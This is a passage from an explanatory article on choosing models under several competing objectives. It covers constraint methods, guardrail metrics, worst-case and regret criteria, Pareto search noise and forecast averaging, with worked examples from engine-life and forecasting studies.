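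Trying more weights would not have helped, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) also found when comparing selection rules for the design of structures. The earlier model with one adjustable number has a front that curves towards zero, so each compromise on it has a weight that selects it. Developers seldom know the shape of their front in advance.

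### Limits on the other outputs

Developers can apply limits during training as well as when choosing between finished models. Take the one-number model again, with errors of $t^2$ and $(t-1)^2$. To get the lowest first error while keeping the second at or below 0.36, developers need $t=0.4$. A weight of 0.6 on the first error gives this result, but they would have to find that weight by trial. The Lagrangian method instead trains on

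$$t^2+\lambda\big[(t-1)^2-0.36\big]$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ along the way. It raises $\lambda$ while the second error is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the error is under the limit. With $\lambda=0$, training pulls $t$ towards 0 and the second error towards 1. The method then raises $\lambda$ until training settles at $\lambda=2/3$ and $t=0.4$.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend methods of this kind for non-negotiable requirements. In one example, a network may use only half of its parameters. Getting within one percentage point of this target took seven training runs with fixed weights, but a method built for limits can do it in one. They also argue that limits keep compromises visible, because raising a limit openly changes the requirement, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. They accept that weights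 may suit softer preferences better. A floor on the loss weights, as in AIFS, is a weaker safeguard than a limit because it gives an output some influence on training but doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024), in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, minimised a forecast's average error while capping the error at each time step. They tested eight kinds of model on nine datasets with four forecast lengths each, or 288 combinations. On average, the caps reduced the variation in error between time steps by 3.5% and mean squared error by 4.5%. These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because they come from the best of six caps for each combination. In some runs the errors never fell within the caps during training, and in others they did but still exceeded the caps on test data. Letting the method loosen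 the caps that were hardest to meet, with a penalty in the loss for doing so, made training more reliable and sometimes improved the test results.

Spotify launches a product change only if at least one success metric improves, tests show that no "guardrail" metric has fallen by more than its allowed margin, no metric gets significantly worse, and the experiment passes validity checks. A team trying to increase music listening might use podcast listening as a guardrail.

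With many guardrails, a good change will often fail one of them by chance. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable risk of rejecting a good change by the number of guardrails plus one (leaving aside the checks for deterioration and validity). With ten guardrails and an acceptable risk of 20%, each test can have a miss rate of only 1.8%, which requires about 2.3 times as many users as a miss rate of 20%.

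A selection rule protects only the outputs it limits. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) chose settings for a wireless base station that serves two classes of device, with average delay limits of 10 milliseconds for one class and 12 for the other. When they enforced only the 10-millisecond limit, the chosen setting broke the 12-millisecond limit in 83% of 100 runs. When they enforced only the 12-millisecond limit, it broke the 10-millisecond limit in 87%. A method that enforced both limits kept the delays largely within them.

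Developers can partly protect outputs they haven't listed by limiting how far the new model's outputs may differ from the old model's, but this limit also rules out large improvements to those outputs.

### The best worst case

Some training methods minimise the worst error directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation sorts the training cases into groups and minimises

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_b q_b L_b,$$

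where $L_b$ is the average loss in group $b$ and the weights $q_b$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so training concentrates on that group until another one becomes the worst. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this to language models, with prompts grouped by difficulty.

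Comparing models by their worst error can mislead when one output is hard for every model. Suppose no model can get its wind error below 5. Model A has errors of 4 on rain and 5 on wind, and model B has errors of 1 and 5.2. Model A has the lower worst error, although it is far worse on rain and barely better on wind. Comparing regret, which is the error minus the lowest achievable error for that output, solves this. If the lowest achievable rain error is 1, the largest regret is 3 for model A and 0.2 for model B.

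Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study regression models whose deployment data may differ from the training data by a limited amount. They prove that minimising worst-case error can lead to much more regret than necessary, by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions, and that minimising worst-case regret avoids this.

A less drastic option is to interpolate between the average error and the error of the worst group, as *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) does. Hounie and colleagues' caps also limit the worst errors while training still lowers the average.

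### Engine-life predictions tuned by two objectives

Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, tested a Pareto search on models that predict how many cycles an aircraft engine has left before it fails. They used four NASA datasets of simulated engines and one dataset of real hard drives. They tuned five kinds of model by explained variance, by a penalty that is larger for late warnings than for early ones, and by both together.

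Explained variance, or $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, and it treats errors in both directions alike. The penalty is summed over all engines and depends on $d$, the predicted remaining life minus the true one. Each engine adds $e^{d/10}-1$ when $d$ is positive and $e^{-d/13}-1$ when $d$ is negative. Overestimating an engine's life by 20 cycles therefore adds 6.4, while underestimating it by 20 adds 3.7. The paper's text swaps the two directions, but its formula penalizes overestimates more, and these delay maintenance. Hakyemez and Gökhan also measured directional imbalance, the gap in percentage points between the shares of predictions that are too high and too low.

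The table averages the engine results over the five kinds of model and the four sets.

| Tuned by | Explained variance | Penalty | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.889 | 678 | 9.1 |
| Penalty | 0.888 | 675 | 9.1 |
| Both | 0.886 | 691 | 6.1 |

Joint tuning reduced the imbalance by a third and left explained variance nearly unchanged, but it is less clear that the better balance is useful. Joint tuning gave a slightly worse penalty than either single objective, and the penalty is the closest of the three measures to the cost of late maintenance. Since overestimates cost more than underestimates, good predictions should lean slightly low rather than be perfectly balanced.

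The advantage in balance also disappeared on two of the five datasets. The table shows the imbalance on each.

| Data | Tuned by explained variance | Tuned by penalty | Tuned by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 (one operating condition, one fault) | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| FD002 (six conditions, one fault) | 9.2 | 13.0 | 6.8 |
| FD003 (one condition, two faults) | 13.4 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| FD004 (six conditions, two faults) | 7.5 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
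| Hard drives | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

On FD001, tuning by the penalty alone gave the lowest imbalance, although the paper's text states that joint tuning gave the lowest on all four engine sets. Joint tuning also had the worst explained variance and penalty on FD001.

The two objectives conflicted on the hard-drive dataset. Tuning by the penalty produced half the penalty that tuning by explained variance did, but lowered explained variance from 0.335 to 0.221. Hakyemez and Gökhan attribute the low imbalance on this dataset to predictions so poor that their errors were nearly random. The figures also look inconsistent. The models with lower explained variance have lower root mean squared errors, which should not happen if all the models were tested on the same cases.

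Even a perfectly balanced model would show an average imbalance of about 8 points by chance on 100 test engines, and about 5 on 250. This averages 6.5 points over the four engine sets, so joint tuning looks about as balanced as the test can show. Its three-point lead over the other methods may be partly luck, since the study used one random seed and only 30 trials per search.

#### How weights return after a Pareto search

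Frommann points out that a Pareto front does not select a model, so developers need another rule for the final choice. Hakyemez and Gökhan rescaled both objectives to the same range and picked the setting with the best weighted sum. This formula could never select B from models A, B and C, even though the search had kept it.

They also calculated the weights from the spread and correlation of the scores on the front. No one has to state a preference, but the weights don't reflect the cost of errors. For the hard drives, the formula gave explained variance 75% of the weight for one kind of network and about 30% for two others, although a late replacement costs the same whichever network made the prediction.

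A Pareto search can still help by showing developers the trade-offs before they commit to one. They can then make the final choice with a limit or a worst-case rule, and either can select B.

### More metrics bring more noise

Each added metric makes a Pareto search less selective. If 50 candidates have scores that are unrelated across metrics, the Pareto front contains four or five of them on average with two metrics, and about 28 with five.

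Some models are on the front only by luck. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned classifiers on credit data for both precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags). Some models on the front in validation were worse than others on both measures in the test data, and a longer search could make this problem worse. The table shows the hypervolume of the fronts for a random forest, which is the area of precision and recall combinations that the selected models beat. The pessimistic score counts only the selected models that did worst on the test data.

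| Settings tried | Validation | Test, optimistic | Test, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

These figures come from one small dataset, but theory also predicts the problem. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that developers can approximately find all the truly Pareto-optimal models from sample data. But they may also find models that are close to optimal on only some of the metrics.

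Adding a metric may also worsen model selection. Nagarsekar and colleagues used their activity score together with validation loss to guide a search. On the hydrophobic core task, one search method then chose networks that ranked the protein variants less accurately, with the correlation falling from 0.311 to 0.273.

Limits are also sensitive to noise. If each measured error has a standard error of 0.5, model B will appear to break the limit of 4 on at least one output 29% of the time.

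Testing the candidates again on separate data reduces the risk of choosing one that did well by chance. Farzaneh and Simeone describe Pareto testing, which uses one part of the data to find the front and order its models from most to least likely to meet the limits. It then tests them in that order on the rest of the data and stops at the first failure. A model passes only if there is strong evidence that it meets every limit. In the wireless example, the method guarantees at least a 90% probability that every setting that passes meets both limits.

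This guarantee takes a lot of data. With a standard error of 0.5, B would pass such a test only about 15% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would raise this to 79% but require about six times as many cases.

### Forecasts that users can re-focus

Developers may not know during training which values will matter to users. In *Goal-Oriented Time-Series Forecasting*, Fechete, Sana and colleagues (2026) trained models that users can later focus on a chosen range of values without retraining. They divided the possible values into segments and gave the model one segment at a time as an extra input. The loss counted mainly cases in which the outcome fell in or near that segment. A second output estimated the probability that the outcome would fall there. When a user names a range, the method either averages the forecasts for its segments, weighted by these probabilities, or uses the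 forecast for the most probable segment. An omnipredictor also serves many users without retraining, but it adapts to their loss functions instead of a range of values.

Results varied widely between models and datasets. On wireless traffic, the best version of the method lowered the average error over all ranges by 6% to 56%, depending on the forecasting model. On electricity use, the gains were 0% to 19%. For the iTransformer model on electricity use, ordinary training was best, and training on segments made the error about three times as large or more.

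Low error within a range can also be misleading. Suppose demand will be either 20 or 80, with equal probability. A model focused on values below 50 forecasts 20, which is exactly right if demand is 20 and off by 60 if it is 80. An evaluation restricted to outcomes below 50 would ignore the second case. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, so users need the estimated probability that demand will be below 50 as well as the focused forecast.

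A test on decisions is therefore more informative. Fechete and colleagues used their forecasts to decide when a mobile network should switch off an extra cell because traffic was low. Their forecasts cut the error in how long the cell was off to a third of the error with ordinary forecasts, an improvement of about an hour a day. The error in energy savings fell from 950 to 337 watts.

### Averaging separately trained models

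Developers can also compromise after training by averaging two models' forecasts. As with the CRPS of a linear pool, the squared error of the averaged forecast is never higher than the mean of the two models' squared errors. If the scores of A, B and C are mean squared errors, averaging A and C gives an error of at most 3 on each output. The averaged forecast meets the limit of 4 and beats B on both outputs, so B is no longer on the Pareto front. If A's and C's errors are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero, the averaged forecast's error is 1.5 on each output.

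A service that can run both models might do better still by taking rain from A and wind from C, with an error of 1 on each. But the two forecasts may not be consistent, for instance if A forecasts rain from a storm that is missing from C's wind forecast. A service also can't take each output from a different model when both scores measure the same forecast, as with calm and stormy days in the UK wind study, where the researchers pooled two models instead.

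The guarantee holds for squared error and other convex losses, but not for every quality users want. For example, averaging two weather maps blurs the storms in them.
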